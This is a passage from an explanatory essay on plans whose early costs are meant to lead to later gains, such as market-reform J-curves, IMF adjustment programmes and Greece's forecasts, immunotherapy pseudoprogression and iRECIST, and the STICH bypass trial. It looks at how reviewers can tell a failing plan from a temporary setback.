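where $g$ is the effect of the government's policy and $s$ is the effect of everything outside its control, such as the loss of Soviet trade. Voters experience $e$, and have to guess how much of it is $g$. Someone who expects a J-curve has a second problem, because even a policy that is certainly doing harm this year might be a good one. A government whose record is poor will naturally encourage both thoughts.

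It is perfectly reasonable to expect a sound reform to cause a fall. But if a fall counts in the reform's favour, as the rise in waits slightly did for the hospital closures, the lack of a fall has to count against it:

$$\frac{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{faulty})} > 1 \quad \text{means that} \quad \frac{P(\text{no fall} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{no fall} \mid \text{faulty})} < 1$$

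This follows because the probabilities of a fall and of no fall add up to one. Now take a voter who grows more confident when output falls this year, because the reform is obviously biting, and who would have grown just as confident if output had risen, because the recovery had obviously begun. Whatever happens, this voter ends up surer than before. They could have raised their confidence without looking at the figures, so the figures have taught them nothing. (A fall in the first year and a rise in the fourth can both support a reform, provided its supporters predicted them in that order. The mistake is to let both possible results for the same year count in its favour.)

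Sachs wrote that how long a country's economy stays depressed depends on how bold and consistent its reforms are, and that a country that wavers can get stuck, as he thought Argentina had for forty-five years. On this account, a long depression is always evidence that politicians lost their nerve, not that the reform was a bad idea. He may well have been right about Eastern Europe, and Hellman's figures fit that view. But the claim can only be tested if someone judges how bold a reform is before seeing how the economy does, because otherwise any failure can be blamed on timidity.

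Yeltsin's promise was easier to test because it set a date, and by the autumn of 1992 it had clearly failed. This was a reason to trust the next promise less, but it did not prove that the Russian reform was faulty, since politicians are often too optimistic about the timing of good plans too.

### Do market reforms usually hurt first?

Przeworski's argument was about market reforms in general, so it should also apply in countries that were never communist. Economists have tested this by comparing what happened after reforms with what would normally have happened without them. In simplified form, they estimate

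$$y_{t+h} - y_{t-1} = \beta_h \, \Delta R_t + \text{other influences}$$

where $\Delta R_t$ is the size of the reform in year $t$ and the left-hand side is the change in output from the year before the reform to $h$ years after it. They make a separate estimate for each $h$. If there is a J-curve, $\beta_h$ should be negative for the first year or two and positive later on.

Most reforms do not have a negative effect at the start. *The Short-Term Effects of Structural Reforms*, by Bouis, Causa and colleagues, examined thirty years of reforms in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The benefits usually took time to arrive in full, but the reforms seldom caused significant losses to the economy as a whole in the meantime, and often brought some early gain. A later OECD study using newer methods, *The short- and medium-term effects of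 structural reforms* by Duran-Franch, Leandro and colleagues (2026), also found measurable short-run gains from many reforms. According to the OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* (2026), cutting taxes on wages, spending more on helping people find work and making dismissal easier can all raise employment within two years. However, its margins of error cover only 68% of the likely range, so a reform that did nothing would appear to have an effect about one time in three.

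IMF researchers Duval, Furceri and colleagues (2016) estimated the size of some of these effects. They used decades of OECD surveys to date major reforms in rich countries, then tracked output and jobs afterwards. Opening industries such as electricity, telephones and transport to competition raised a country's output by about 1.5% after four years and 2.25% after seven. In the industries concerned, output was no higher in the first year but more than 10% higher by the fourth. Cutting unemployment benefits lowered the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point after one year and one and a half points after four.

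Duval and colleagues' results on competition show that a convincing theoretical argument for a J-curve can still be wrong. In their mathematical model of the economy, opening a market causes an early loss of output and jobs because established firms shrink faster than new ones grow. Przeworski's reasoning is much the same. The loss did not appear in the historical data, where the early effect was, if anything, a small gain. One possible reason is that established firms become more efficient as soon as they face competition, which the model leaves out.

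Making it easier to dismiss workers is the clearest case of a reform that can hurt early. On average it had no significant effect on employment, but that average combines gains when the economy was strong with losses when it was weak. In a slump, many firms want to cut workers and do so as soon as the law allows, while the extra hiring comes slowly or not at all. Bouis and colleagues found signs of similar losses in severely depressed economies after reforms to job protection and to unemployment benefits.

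Some of this early harm is avoidable. Duval and colleagues suggest passing a law that makes dismissal easier but delaying its effect until the economy has recovered, or applying it only to new contracts. Firms then have a reason to hire straight away and no new opportunity to fire. These approaches don't work for every reform. If a government announces that it will open a market in two years, new firms wait for the opening while established ones start cutting back at once. Still, an overseer can ask whether any plan with early harm could achieve the same benefit without it.

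These reforms were much smaller than the replacement of an entire economic system, and we can infer little from gains of 2% about falls of 20 or 40%. Latin America offers a somewhat closer comparison, because many of its governments opened up heavily controlled economies in the 1990s. *The Macroeconomic and Socioeconomic Effects of Structural Reforms in Latin America* (David, Komatsuzaki and Pienknagura, 2021) studied seventeen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Five years after a large reform, output was 2.4% higher than it would otherwise have been and employment was 1.7% higher. Because countries often decide when to reform based on how their economies are doing, the researchers checked the result using only the part of each country's reforms that followed a wave of reforms among its neighbours. This check supported the estimates. However, inequality and poverty got slightly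 worse, so some people may have lost out while others gained.

The early harm can also fail to show up in output. Gans-Morse and Nichter (2008), in *Economic Reforms and Democracy*, found a J-curve in the democracy scores of sixteen Latin American countries between 1970 and 1995. The scores tended to fall during market reforms and end up higher in the long run. One explanation is that the hardship sets off riots and unrest. Another is that reformers who expect opposition gather power to overcome it, as President Alberto Fujimori did when he disbanded Peru's legislature in 1992. An early loss of democracy is more dangerous than a temporary loss of output because, if the plan turns out to be bad, the people who should stop it may no longer be able to.

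## IMF adjustment programmes and the forecasts behind them

The IMF lent to many of the governments that carried out the post-communist reforms. Voters could stop those reforms only at an election, but the IMF has a chance to stop a programme every few months, because it pays its loans in instalments and reviews each borrower's progress along the way. The IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a presentation to campaign groups, dates its first guidelines for such lending to 1968. Few institutions have spent as long overseeing plans with early costs and promised later gains. The IMF also publishes its forecasts, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

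### How a programme works

A government usually goes to the IMF when it is running out of foreign currency to pay for imports and repay its debts. IMF staff and the government agree on a plan, which nearly always includes cutting the budget deficit and often includes higher interest rates, a weaker currency and new laws on trade, jobs or state companies. Such plans are commonly called *structural adjustment*. The staff forecast output, prices and debt under the plan, and the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, decides whether to lend.

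The loan comes with conditions, some of which the government has to meet before it gets any money. Greece, for example, had to raise its main sales tax from 21% to 23% in 2010. The government then has to hit numerical targets on fixed dates, such as a limit on state spending, and pass reforms by agreed deadlines.

If the government misses a binding numerical target, the IMF withholds the next instalment unless its Board grants a waiver. According to the IMF, the Board may grant one if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, perhaps because the miss was small or the government is already correcting it. A missed deadline for a reform needs no waiver, and the Board considers it alongside the rest of the programme.

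The IMF therefore combines staged commitment (approving a plan one part at a time) with regular checkpoints. The weak point is the waiver, which excuses a missed target. A government that misses a target because of a hurricane deserves a waiver, but to grant it the Board must already believe that the plan will work, which the target was supposed to help it judge. In 2002 IMF staff admitted that the guidance on waivers and other matters had come to be interpreted so loosely that it had lost much of its force. A 2005 IMF review found that waivers for missed reforms were no rarer, although governments more often carried out the reforms eventually.

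Most of the conditions test whether the government has done what it promised, so a programme can meet them even if those measures don't have the effects that were forecast.

### Whether the programmes paid off

Economists have argued for decades about whether structural adjustment makes countries richer. This is hard to measure mainly because countries borrow from the IMF when they are already in trouble. Suppose that a country in crisis would shrink by 3% next year without a loan and by 1% with one, while countries that aren't in crisis grow by 3%. The loan raises the country's growth by two percentage points. But if we compare borrowers with non-borrowers, the loan appears to lower growth by four points. If we instead compare the borrower with its previous year, when it shrank by 6%, the loan appears to add five points, although three of them would have come without it.

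What we want to know is

$$\text{effect} = \text{growth with the programme} - \text{growth of the same country without it}$$

and nobody can observe the last term. Early studies mostly used one of the two simple comparisons. *IMF Programs and Economic Growth in the DRC* (2020), on the Democratic Republic of Congo, tabulates them. Of nine studies that compared countries before and after a programme, three found faster growth and six found no effect. Of eight that compared borrowers with other countries, one found a gain, one a loss and six nothing.

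Przeworski, whose J-curve argument appeared in the last section, later tested IMF programmes with a more careful method. In *The effect of IMF programs on economic growth*, Przeworski and Vreeland (2000) modelled which governments seek a loan and which ones the IMF accepts, then used this to allow for hidden differences, such as political will, that might affect both borrowing and growth. They estimated that a programme lowers growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for as long as it lasts. Countries that left a programme grew faster than if they had stayed, but no faster than if they had never joined. On these estimates, the economy goes through the early fall of the J-curve without later getting the extra growth to make up for it.

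Barro and Lee (2005), in *IMF programs: Who is chosen and what are the effects?*, looked for an instrument, meaning something that makes a loan more likely without affecting growth in any other way. They noticed that countries get more and larger loans if more of their citizens work at the IMF or if they have close ties to the United States and the big European countries. Using these connections as instruments, they too found that spending more time in programmes reduces growth. The method fails if the connections affect growth in other ways, which they might, since a close American ally may also get more aid and trade.

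Many countries borrowed repeatedly. A second loan may be the next step of a long plan or a sign that the first loan failed, so we can't simply count it against the IMF. Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, examined the twenty countries that received the most adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999. None had achieved reasonable growth while avoiding serious policy problems such as very high inflation. Using an instrumental variable, he found no evidence that repeated loans improved policy or growth. If the loans were stages of a long plan, twenty years should have been enough for at least a few countries to show results.

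Bas and Stone (2014), in *Adverse Selection and Growth under IMF Programs*, argued that the governments keenest to borrow are those with the worst prospects. Once they allowed for this, they found that programmes raised growth on average. Przeworski and Vreeland, who also made a serious attempt to deal with selection, had found that programmes lowered it.

The most useful recent work on growth, *IMF Programs and Growth* (2026), reanalysed 994 estimates that two other economists, Balima and Sokolova, had gathered from 36 studies. It found no robust evidence that programmes raise growth on average, but it did not establish that the effect is zero. Positive results appear more often in studies of poorer countries, longer periods or the years after an economy has stabilised. Negative or null results appear more often in studies that model which countries enter programmes or that concentrate on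 the years of cuts. A real J-curve would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if economies recovered from crises on their own and the recovery was wrongly attributed to the IMF.

Evidence on poverty and health is less divided. *The effects of International Monetary Fund programs* (2025) reviewed research on social outcomes and found that the most rigorous studies tend to agree that programmes do significant social harm. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, which summarises 21 recent academic studies and some of the IMF's own research, links programmes to more poverty, inequality and newborn deaths. It also reports that programmes have become better at raising growth. So a programme could eventually raise output and still leave many people worse off.

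The sizes of these effects are harder to estimate. Stuckler, King and Basu (2008) found about 17% more deaths from tuberculosis in post-communist countries with IMF programmes. But the 2025 review lists this study among those vulnerable to selection bias, since the countries in the deepest crises had the most reason to borrow and the most trouble paying for clinics.

The IMF's main defence is that its critics compare programmes with an alternative that was never available. Introducing a review of 133 programmes from 2011 to 2017, the IMF (2019) describes them as "shock absorbers" for countries that already face serious threats. The loan lets the government cut more slowly than it would have to if nobody lent to it, and may persuade others to lend.

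Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li (2024), economists at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, tested the second claim in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy*. They compared 38 unusually large loans with 73 ordinary ones, and used data from 1990 to 2022 to estimate how programmes affected private investment from abroad. A simple comparison showed no clear effect. They then used an instrument based on the fact that a country's past borrowing predicts its future borrowing better when the IMF is short of money. With this method, programmes appeared to attract private money. However, the benefit came from the ordinary loans, and large loans made during several crises at once, such as Greece's, seemed to put investors off.

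### Greece's forecasts

In early 2010 the Greek government could no longer borrow from investors at a rate it could afford. Its 2009 deficit turned out to be more than 15% of annual output. In May the IMF, the European Commission and the European Central Bank agreed to a €110 billion rescue. The IMF's share was €30 billion, the largest loan in its history relative to the borrower's financial stake in the organisation.

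Greece used the euro, so it couldn't make its exports cheaper by letting its currency fall. It would have to cut its deficit, bring down wages and reform its economy to make firms more productive. The IMF expected output to shrink for two years and start growing in 2012. The IMF staff's own evaluation, *Greece* (2013), contains the forecast and the outcome. In the table, 2009 output is 100, and the later figures are calculated from the evaluation's growth rates.

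| Year | Output, forecast in May 2010 | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 100 | 100 |
| 2010 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 2011 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| 2012 | 94.5 | 82.7 |

Unemployment, which had been 9.4% in 2009, was supposed to reach 15% in 2012. It reached about 25%.

The IMF's growth forecast for Greece looked accurate in the first year. Output in 2010 came within a percentage point of it, and until statisticians revised the figures in October 2012, the fall looked even smaller than predicted. The forecast clearly failed in 2011, when output shrank by 7.1% instead of the predicted 2.6%. Even so, the IMF largely kept its original growth forecasts until its fifth review, in December 2011, when it delayed the predicted recovery to 2014.

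### How much the cuts reduced output

When a government spends less or taxes more, people have less money to spend, and output falls. Economists call the size of this effect the *fiscal multiplier*. With a multiplier of 0.5, cutting the deficit by €1 billion reduces output by €500 million. The IMF assumed a multiplier of 0.5 for Greece in 2010 and about twice that in later versions of the programme.

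The plan was to tighten the budget by about 10% of output between 2009 and 2011, after allowing for the recession's effect on taxes and spending. By a rough calculation, this would lower output by about 5% with a multiplier of 0.5 and by about 10% with a multiplier of 1. That difference of about 5 points is roughly the gap between forecast and actual output in 2011. The gap in 2012 was about 12 points, which is probably too large to be due to the multiplier alone.

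The same mistake seems to have affected forecasts for much of Europe. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested this for the IMF, where Blanchard was chief economist. For each country $i$, they took the difference between actual and forecast growth and related it to the size of the budget cuts and tax rises that the government was planning when the forecast was made:

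$$\text{actual growth}_i - \text{forecast growth}_i = \alpha + \beta \times \text{planned tightening}_i + \text{other causes}_i$$

The forecasters already knew about the planned tightening, so if they had judged its effect correctly, it would not predict their errors and $\beta$ would be close to zero. Blanchard and Leigh estimated $\beta$ at about −1.1 for the early part of the crisis, so if one country planned to tighten by 1% of its output more than another, its growth fell short of the forecast by about 1.1 percentage points more. The true multiplier was therefore about one point higher than the forecasters had assumed.

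A shock that hit all of Europe equally would change $\alpha$ but not $\beta$, so a general recession can't explain the result. But countries that planned large cuts also tended to have frightened investors and weak banks, which would have hurt growth anyway. An article in the Italian journal Economia e Politica reports that taking interest rates into account shrinks the effect from 1.1 to 0.8, which is still statistically significant. The OECD objected that the result depends on including Greece, according to *Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates* by CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasters. Blanchard and Leigh themselves found a weaker relation in later years, perhaps because forecasters had learned from their mistake or because multipliers had fallen.

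### A faulty plan, poor implementation or bad luck

By the middle of 2011, reviewers could see that the Greek economy was doing much worse than forecast. The plan might have been flawed, the government might not have carried it out, or something outside the plan might have gone wrong. These explanations call for different responses, and the reviewers had some evidence to help them judge which was right.

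The government had made the painful cuts. Despite the recession, it reduced its deficit, excluding interest payments, by about 8% of output in two years, slightly more than the target. A failure to make the cuts therefore does not explain the missed growth forecast.

The reforms meant to restore growth in Greece went badly. Parliament passed a law to open closed professions, but the legal and pharmacy professions stayed closed. By September 2011, the government had sold €0.4 billion of state property, against a target of €1.7 billion. Two months earlier, the IMF had raised its forecast for total sales from about €10 billion to €50 billion. Greece was therefore suffering the full early harm of the plan while making little progress on the changes that were supposed to bring the later benefits.

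Some of the progress that reviewers saw was misleading, in ways that resemble reward hacking. Greece met its deficit target for the end of 2010 partly because state bodies had left bills unpaid, which the target did not count. These bills exceeded the IMF's separate, non-binding limit by about €3 billion, and the IMF then changed the definition to include them. In 2011 Greece also completed 404 tax audits of wealthy people against a target of 400, largely by offering taxpayers temporary incentives, but sales tax collection became less efficient that year.

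Outside events did some damage, but probably not enough to excuse the forecast. The IMF had expected the euro area to grow by 3.2% in total from 2010 to 2012, and it grew by 1.0%. Greece exported too little for the shortfall to matter much. European leaders' open talk of Greece leaving the euro did more harm, and Greek banks lost 30% of their deposits. But that talk was partly a response to the programme's failure, so it wasn't entirely bad luck.

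The plan had a flaw that a careful reader could have found in May 2010. The IMF estimated that Greece's costs were 20 to 30% too high for it to compete with other countries, but the IMF's forecasts implied that only about 3% of the necessary improvement would happen by 2013. It still expected the economy to start growing in 2012, while wages were too high, banks were under strain and the government was still cutting spending. The IMF evaluators ask where the growth was supposed to come from. They also note that assuming prices would fall slowly made Greece's debt look easier to repay, because debt becomes a larger burden when prices and incomes fall.

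The failed forecast should have made reviewers doubt the plan in mid-2011, especially its multiplier. They could have done so without deciding how much to blame the government, because the cuts were on schedule and did more damage than expected. But the lenders did not relax the deficit targets until December. The recession had reduced tax revenue, so keeping them required more cuts, and in 2011 Greece adopted new measures worth 10.5% of output over four years.

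### The IMF's defence of the Greek programme

The IMF's evaluators criticise the forecasts but think the programme was necessary and its policies broadly right. Greece had lost access to loans, and slower cuts would have required more money than the European lenders were prepared to give. If Greece had defaulted in 2010, it would have had to balance its budget, apart from interest, within months, and the recession would probably have been worse. Private forecasters did no better than the IMF, predicting in May 2010 that the Greek economy would shrink by 1.6% in 2011, a smaller fall than the IMF predicted.

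Many economists outside the IMF argued at the time that Greece could not repay its debts and should get debt relief immediately. The evaluators largely concede this, writing that early relief would have been better for Greece but that the other euro countries would not accept it. By the time private lenders had to take losses in March 2012, many had already been repaid, and public loans to Greece had replaced theirs.

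Whether the programme malfunctioned therefore depends on whose standards we use. It gave European governments the time they wanted to protect their banks and other weak euro members, and the evaluators call it a "holding operation". Greeks had been promised a recovery but got a second programme instead. *Greece* (2017), the IMF's evaluation of that second programme, reports that the country made significant progress in correcting its imbalances, at a "high cost to society", but still faced serious risks.

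### Why reviewers often kept paying

A reviewer who stops a loan can cause the crisis the loan was meant to prevent. At each review in Greece, the choice was between a probable default now and a possible recovery later. That choice looked much the same every time, even as recovery became less likely. Stopping the loan would also have endangered other countries and the money the IMF had already lent.

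The IMF had a rule to protect it from this situation, which allowed a loan this large only if the country's debt was very likely to be sustainable. *Living with Rules* (Schadler, 2016) describes how IMF staff judged that Greece did not meet this standard, even assuming it carried out the whole programme. The Board approved the loan and, at the same meeting, added an exception to the rule for cases where a default might spread to other countries. It removed the exception in 2016.

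Political pressure may also affect IMF decisions. According to Boston University's summary, countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans on easy terms. If so, a favourable review may partly reflect a country's alliances rather than the plan's prospects.

The IMF does sometimes stop, though. Montiel and colleagues found that 45% of the large programmes and 47% of the ordinary ones went off track before they were complete. Governments met about 90% of their binding numerical targets, but that figure covers only reviews that took place. If a government missed its targets so badly that the IMF never completed the review, those misses are not counted. An overseer who looked only at the 90% would think the programmes were going much better than they were.

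About a third of the programmes that Montiel and colleagues could rate were successful, meaning that the country became less vulnerable, or stayed at low risk, and did not need another loan. They could rate only about half of the programmes, so this figure is fairly uncertain. It also treats any programme that was followed by another loan as unsuccessful, even if a second stage was sensible.

It is even harder to tell from the record whether the IMF stopped the right programmes. Zaborovskiy (2026), in *The Role of Budget Support in Growth and Adjustment*, studied a hundred programmes in poor countries and found particularly bad growth where programmes went off track. Losing the loan may have hurt these countries, or the programmes may have gone off track because the economies were already failing, in which case the IMF was right to stop. This is the selection problem again, and it makes it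 hard for the Board to learn from the programmes it was wrong to stop.

### Optimistic forecasts and the 2026 review

The IMF overestimated Greece's growth by an unusually wide margin, but Montiel and colleagues found that it tended to overestimate growth in both large and ordinary programmes. In the large ones, growth fell sharply. It then recovered to slightly above its earlier rate, but stayed well below the IMF's forecasts. In a 2018 review, the IMF called its projections "overly optimistic", according to *The IMF's 2025 conditionality review* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on IMF policy. A 2011 IMF review had found no overall bias in the growth forecasts.

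The forecasts are probably optimistic partly because the Board can lend only if they show that the country will be able to repay, so a gloomy forecast can prevent a programme. This optimism makes the checkpoints less useful, because even sound programmes will tend to miss their growth forecasts, and the Board has to judge whether a miss is larger than usual.

In September 2026, the IMF finished its latest review of programme design, which covered programmes from 2018 to 2024. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that future programmes will regularly compare results with the original targets, which should make it harder for several small revisions to hide a large failure. Staff will also plan in advance for worse-than-expected outcomes and assess programmes more systematically when they end. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of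 Conditionality* (2026) describes a panel, held before the review finished, that questioned whether the IMF was really applying its own research on growth forecasts and multipliers.

Most directors supported early cuts where necessary and feasible, but several warned against them as a general rule, especially for poor or unstable countries. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) calls early cuts a return to failed shock therapy that puts the burden on ordinary people. A government that has lost all its lenders may have no slower option. Where a slower option exists, early cuts carry an extra risk, because most of the harm will be done before a review can show whether the IMF estimated the multiplier correctly, and early figures can look fine, as they did in Greece's first year.

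## Treatments that seem to make patients worse before they get better

Patients usually seek treatment when they are already getting worse, much as countries go to the IMF in a crisis. If they decline further, their doctors have to work out whether the treatment is failing, whether they would have declined without it, or whether the decline is a stage of recovery. Doctors are better placed than economists to do this because they have often given the same treatment to thousands of people and can sometimes assign it at random.

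Cancer immunotherapy can make tumours look larger on a scan while it is destroying them. Heart bypass surgery does real early harm because it kills some patients, but in one large trial, people assigned to surgery were more likely to be alive ten years later than those who were not.

### Why a dying tumour can look larger

The immune system's T cells can kill cancer cells, but many tumours hold them back by exploiting the brakes that stop T cells from attacking healthy tissue. Drugs called *immune checkpoint inhibitors* block those brakes. According to Jia, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The potential mechanism, recognition and clinical significance of tumor pseudoprogression after immunotherapy*, T cells then enter the tumour and kill cancer cells, which release substances that attract more immune cells as they die. The tumour swells and may bleed, and the dead tissue takes time to clear,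 so the tumour can be larger than before while containing fewer living cancer cells. Doctors call this *pseudoprogression* because "progression" means that a cancer is growing or spreading.

Tissue samples support this explanation. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 cases of pseudoprogression in *Continuing immune checkpoint inhibitors after pseudoprogression improves survival in lung cancer patients*. Doctors had taken a tissue sample in 14 of these cases. Twelve samples were full of immune cells, and only two showed remaining cancer cells.

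Pseudoprogression can still hurt the patient, because swelling that does little damage in a lung can be dangerous inside the skull. Jia and colleagues describe someone with melanoma in the brain whose mental state changed 11 days after treatment. Surgeons removed one of the enlarged tumours and found a lot of inflammation and only isolated clusters of cancer cells. This suggested that the drug was working, but the patient died three weeks later.

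### The iRECIST rule

Cancer trials usually judge treatments by a set of criteria called RECIST. Under the standard version, a large enough increase in tumour size counts as progression, even if the tumours later shrink. In 2017 the group responsible for the criteria published a version for immunotherapy, which *iRECIST* (Seymour, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017) sets out in detail. *iRECIST* (Persigehl, Lennartz and Schwartz, 2020), a guide for radiologists, also gives the thresholds below.

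Suppose a patient starts treatment with three tumours whose diameters add up to 100 mm, and nine weeks later the total is 125 mm. This counts as progression because the total has grown by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its lowest point so far. (A new tumour would also count, as would clear growth in tumours that doctors can see but can't measure reliably.) But iRECIST treats the progression as unconfirmed.

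The doctors then check whether the patient is clinically stable. A stable patient can do as much as before, has no marked increase in pain, breathlessness or other symptoms of the cancer, and doesn't need stronger painkillers or other extra relief. Patients who are not stable should stop taking the drug, while stable patients can stay on it and have another scan four to eight weeks after the first. The table shows what different totals on that scan mean if nothing else has grown or appeared.

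| Total on the second scan | Result |
|---|---|
| 131 mm | Progression confirmed, because the total has grown by at least another 5 mm |
| 127 mm | Progression still unconfirmed |
| 110 mm | Stable disease, and the earlier growth no longer counts |
| 68 mm | Partial response, because the total is at least 30% below its starting point |

If the total falls to 68 mm, later growth is measured from that figure. A rise to 82 mm would then be a new unconfirmed progression and would need its own confirmation, even though the tumours would still be smaller than at the start.

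iRECIST is a better way to grant extra time than the IMF's waivers, because a doctor can apply it without having to believe that the drug is working. Patients get more time based on their condition, and the rule sets in advance when that time ends and what counts as failure.

If the second scan shows no change, the rule leaves the progression unconfirmed, and this can happen several times in a row. Seymour and colleagues allow a longer wait where pseudoprogression is well documented, especially if no other effective treatment exists, but the trial's plan must justify this beforehand. They wrote the rule to make trial results comparable and advise against using it to guide ordinary care.

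### How often the growth is false

According to Seymour and colleagues, fewer than one in ten patients have pseudoprogression. The table gives combined estimates from many studies. The lymphoma estimate comes from *Incidence of Immune-Mediated Pseudoprogression of Lymphoma Treated with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, and the others come from an analysis reported in *NSCLC Biomarkers to Predict Response to Immunotherapy with Checkpoint Inhibitors (ICI)*.

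| Cancer | Treated patients who had pseudoprogression |
|---|---|
| Head and neck | about 2% (one patient in 45) |
| Lung (the most common type) | 5.0% |
| Melanoma | 6.4% |
| Genital and urinary organs, including kidney | 7.0% |
| Lymphoma | 10.4% |

The rate also varied by drug. In melanoma, it was 9.7% with drugs that block CTLA-4, one of the immune system's brakes, and 5.7% with drugs that block another brake, PD-1, or its partner PD-L1.

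These figures are shares of everyone treated, including people whose tumours never grew. A doctor looking at a scan that shows growth needs to know how often such growth is false. If tumours grow in 40 of 100 patients and the growth is false in 5 of those 40, the chance that a given patient's growth is false is one in eight. Persigehl and colleagues conclude that growth is more likely to be real than false.

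The chance was higher in a study of advanced kidney cancer by Caeyman, Mammone and colleagues (2026), *Incidence and impact of pseudoprogression and mixed responses*. It covered 100 patients at two Belgian hospitals who had received two checkpoint inhibitors together. The first scan showed growth in 40 patients, and 12 of them (30%) later responded. In 23 of the 40, some tumours had grown while others had shrunk, and 9 of these patients responded. Only 3 of the other 17 did. A mixed scan therefore looks more hopeful, though with so few patients the difference could be chance.

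The 30% may be somewhat too high. Caeyman and colleagues left out five patients whose only scan during treatment showed growth. If that growth was real in all five, the share falls to 27%. They also re-read every scan looking for unusual responses and found mixed ones in 24% of patients, compared with 5% in a larger study from Germany and Switzerland. In their earlier study of patients who took only one of the two drugs, about one in seven with early growth did well later.

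If the hospitals had stopped treatment at the first sign of growth, they would have wrongly stopped treating 12 patients, about a quarter of all those who eventually responded. Because they carried on, 28 other patients stayed on a drug that wasn't helping them, typically for about 12 more weeks. Patients with pseudoprogression did almost as well in the long run as those who responded straight away, so stopping wrongly could shorten someone's life by years. Whether it was right to carry on depends on how much harm the extra weeks did to the 28 patients who didn't benefit.

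### What waiting costs when the growth is real

A patient whose growth is real spends the wait on a drug that isn't working and may become too weak for the next one. *Clinical and Biological Factors Associated with Pseudoprogression Under Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, by Toulet, Seegers and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of the risk. They searched the records of a French cancer centre for patients whose doctors had suspected pseudoprogression and kept them on treatment. They found 123, of whom 56 had pseudoprogression and 67 had real growth. (These numbers don't show how often growth is false, because the search picked out patients whose notes mentioned the possibility.)

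The next scan usually came about nine weeks later. By then, 11 of the 67 patients with real growth spent most of the day in bed or a chair, or could no longer look after themselves at all. None of the 56 with pseudoprogression had declined that far. Some of the 11 would probably have deteriorated on any treatment, so the wait may not have caused every decline. But the study excluded patients who died before their next scan, so it misses the worst outcomes.

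For a few patients, continuing treatment may be harmful. Doctors call it *hyperprogression* when a tumour grows at least twice as fast during treatment as it did before. Caeyman and colleagues cite estimates of 1–7% in advanced kidney cancer, and say one possible cause is that the drug disturbs the immune system in ways that help the tumour. Doctors can't identify hyperprogression from a single scan during treatment, because they also need to know how fast the tumour was growing beforehand. Even then, it is hard to show that the drug is responsible, since some cancers speed up on their own.

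The test of clinical stability is meant to catch such patients early. Severe decline is strong evidence that growth is real, since none of the pseudoprogression patients in France declined severely. But staying fairly well is much weaker evidence that growth is false, because 84% of the patients with real growth also avoided severe decline. If a patient starts with the kidney study's 30% chance of false growth, avoiding severe decline raises that chance only to about 34%.

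### What blood tests and tumour size add

Blood tests can help, though none is good enough to replace the second scan. Toulet and colleagues found that when doctors first suspected pseudoprogression, patients whose growth was real typically had higher levels of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release. A randomly chosen patient with real growth would have a higher level than a randomly chosen patient with pseudoprogression about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. The true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 80%.

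Dying cancer cells shed DNA into the blood, so doctors can use it to estimate how much living cancer remains without measuring the cancer's size. *Lessons learned from a decade of immune checkpoint inhibition* reports that some studies have found that the amount of this DNA falls in pseudoprogression and rises when growth is real. Zheng, Chi and Guo (2026) report in *Circulating tumor DNA molecular response as a complementary biomarker to RECIST* that early changes in this DNA are linked to survival, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough for trials to measure these changes instead of survival. The tests are also expensive and slow, and laboratories don't all do them the same way.

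How much a tumour grows may be a more practical guide. In *Optimizing the clinical assessment of pseudoprogression in patients with solid tumors*, Fountoukidis, Tina and colleagues (2026) combined 13 studies and found that tumours grew by an average of 33% during pseudoprogression and more than doubled in size in only 3.9% of cases. They suggest that doctors treat a doubling as a strong sign of real progression.

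That advice may be right, but the evidence for it has a weakness. Doctors can recognise pseudoprogression only if they continue the treatment and see the tumour shrink or stop growing. If they usually stop when a tumour has doubled, any pseudoprogression among those patients goes unrecorded, and doubling will look like a more reliable sign of real growth than it is. A hospital board has the same difficulty learning from plans it was wrong to stop.

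A similar problem affects the evidence that seems strongest for continuing treatment. Of Huang and colleagues' 40 lung cancer patients with pseudoprogression, the 30 who stayed on the drug lived for a median of 16.6 months, while the 10 who stopped lived for a median of 7.4 months. The groups were similar in age and type of cancer. But doctors and patients chose who continued, and they probably stopped more often when a patient was doing badly, so those who stopped might have died sooner even if they had stayed on the drug.

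### Bypass surgery in the STICH trial

The Surgical Treatment for Ischemic Heart Failure trial (STICH) avoided this problem by assigning treatments at random. Its patients had narrowed coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood, and their heart's main chamber pumped out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. A healthy heart pumps out more than half. In a bypass operation, surgeons use a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around the narrowed part of an artery. This might strengthen the heart, but surgery is dangerous for someone whose heart is so weak.

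Between 2002 and 2007, researchers at 99 hospitals in 22 countries randomly assigned 610 patients to surgery plus medicines and 602 to medicines alone. They knew surgery would cause some early deaths, so to limit them they required each surgeon to have operated on at least 25 similar patients, with no more than 5% dying.

*Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reported results up to November 2010, after a median follow-up of 56 months. *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2016) extended the median follow-up to 9.8 years. The figures below for the later periods are the differences between the published totals.

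| Deaths | Surgery (610 patients) | Medicines alone (602 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 22 | 7 |
| From then to November 2010 | 196 | 237 |
| From then to November 2015 | 141 | 154 |
| **Total** | **359 (58.9%)** | **398 (66.1%)** |

In the first month, patients assigned to surgery were about three times as likely to die as the other patients. The surgery group's total number of deaths stayed higher for more than two years, but was lower from then until the end of the study. Median survival was 7.73 years in the surgery group and 6.29 years in the other group.

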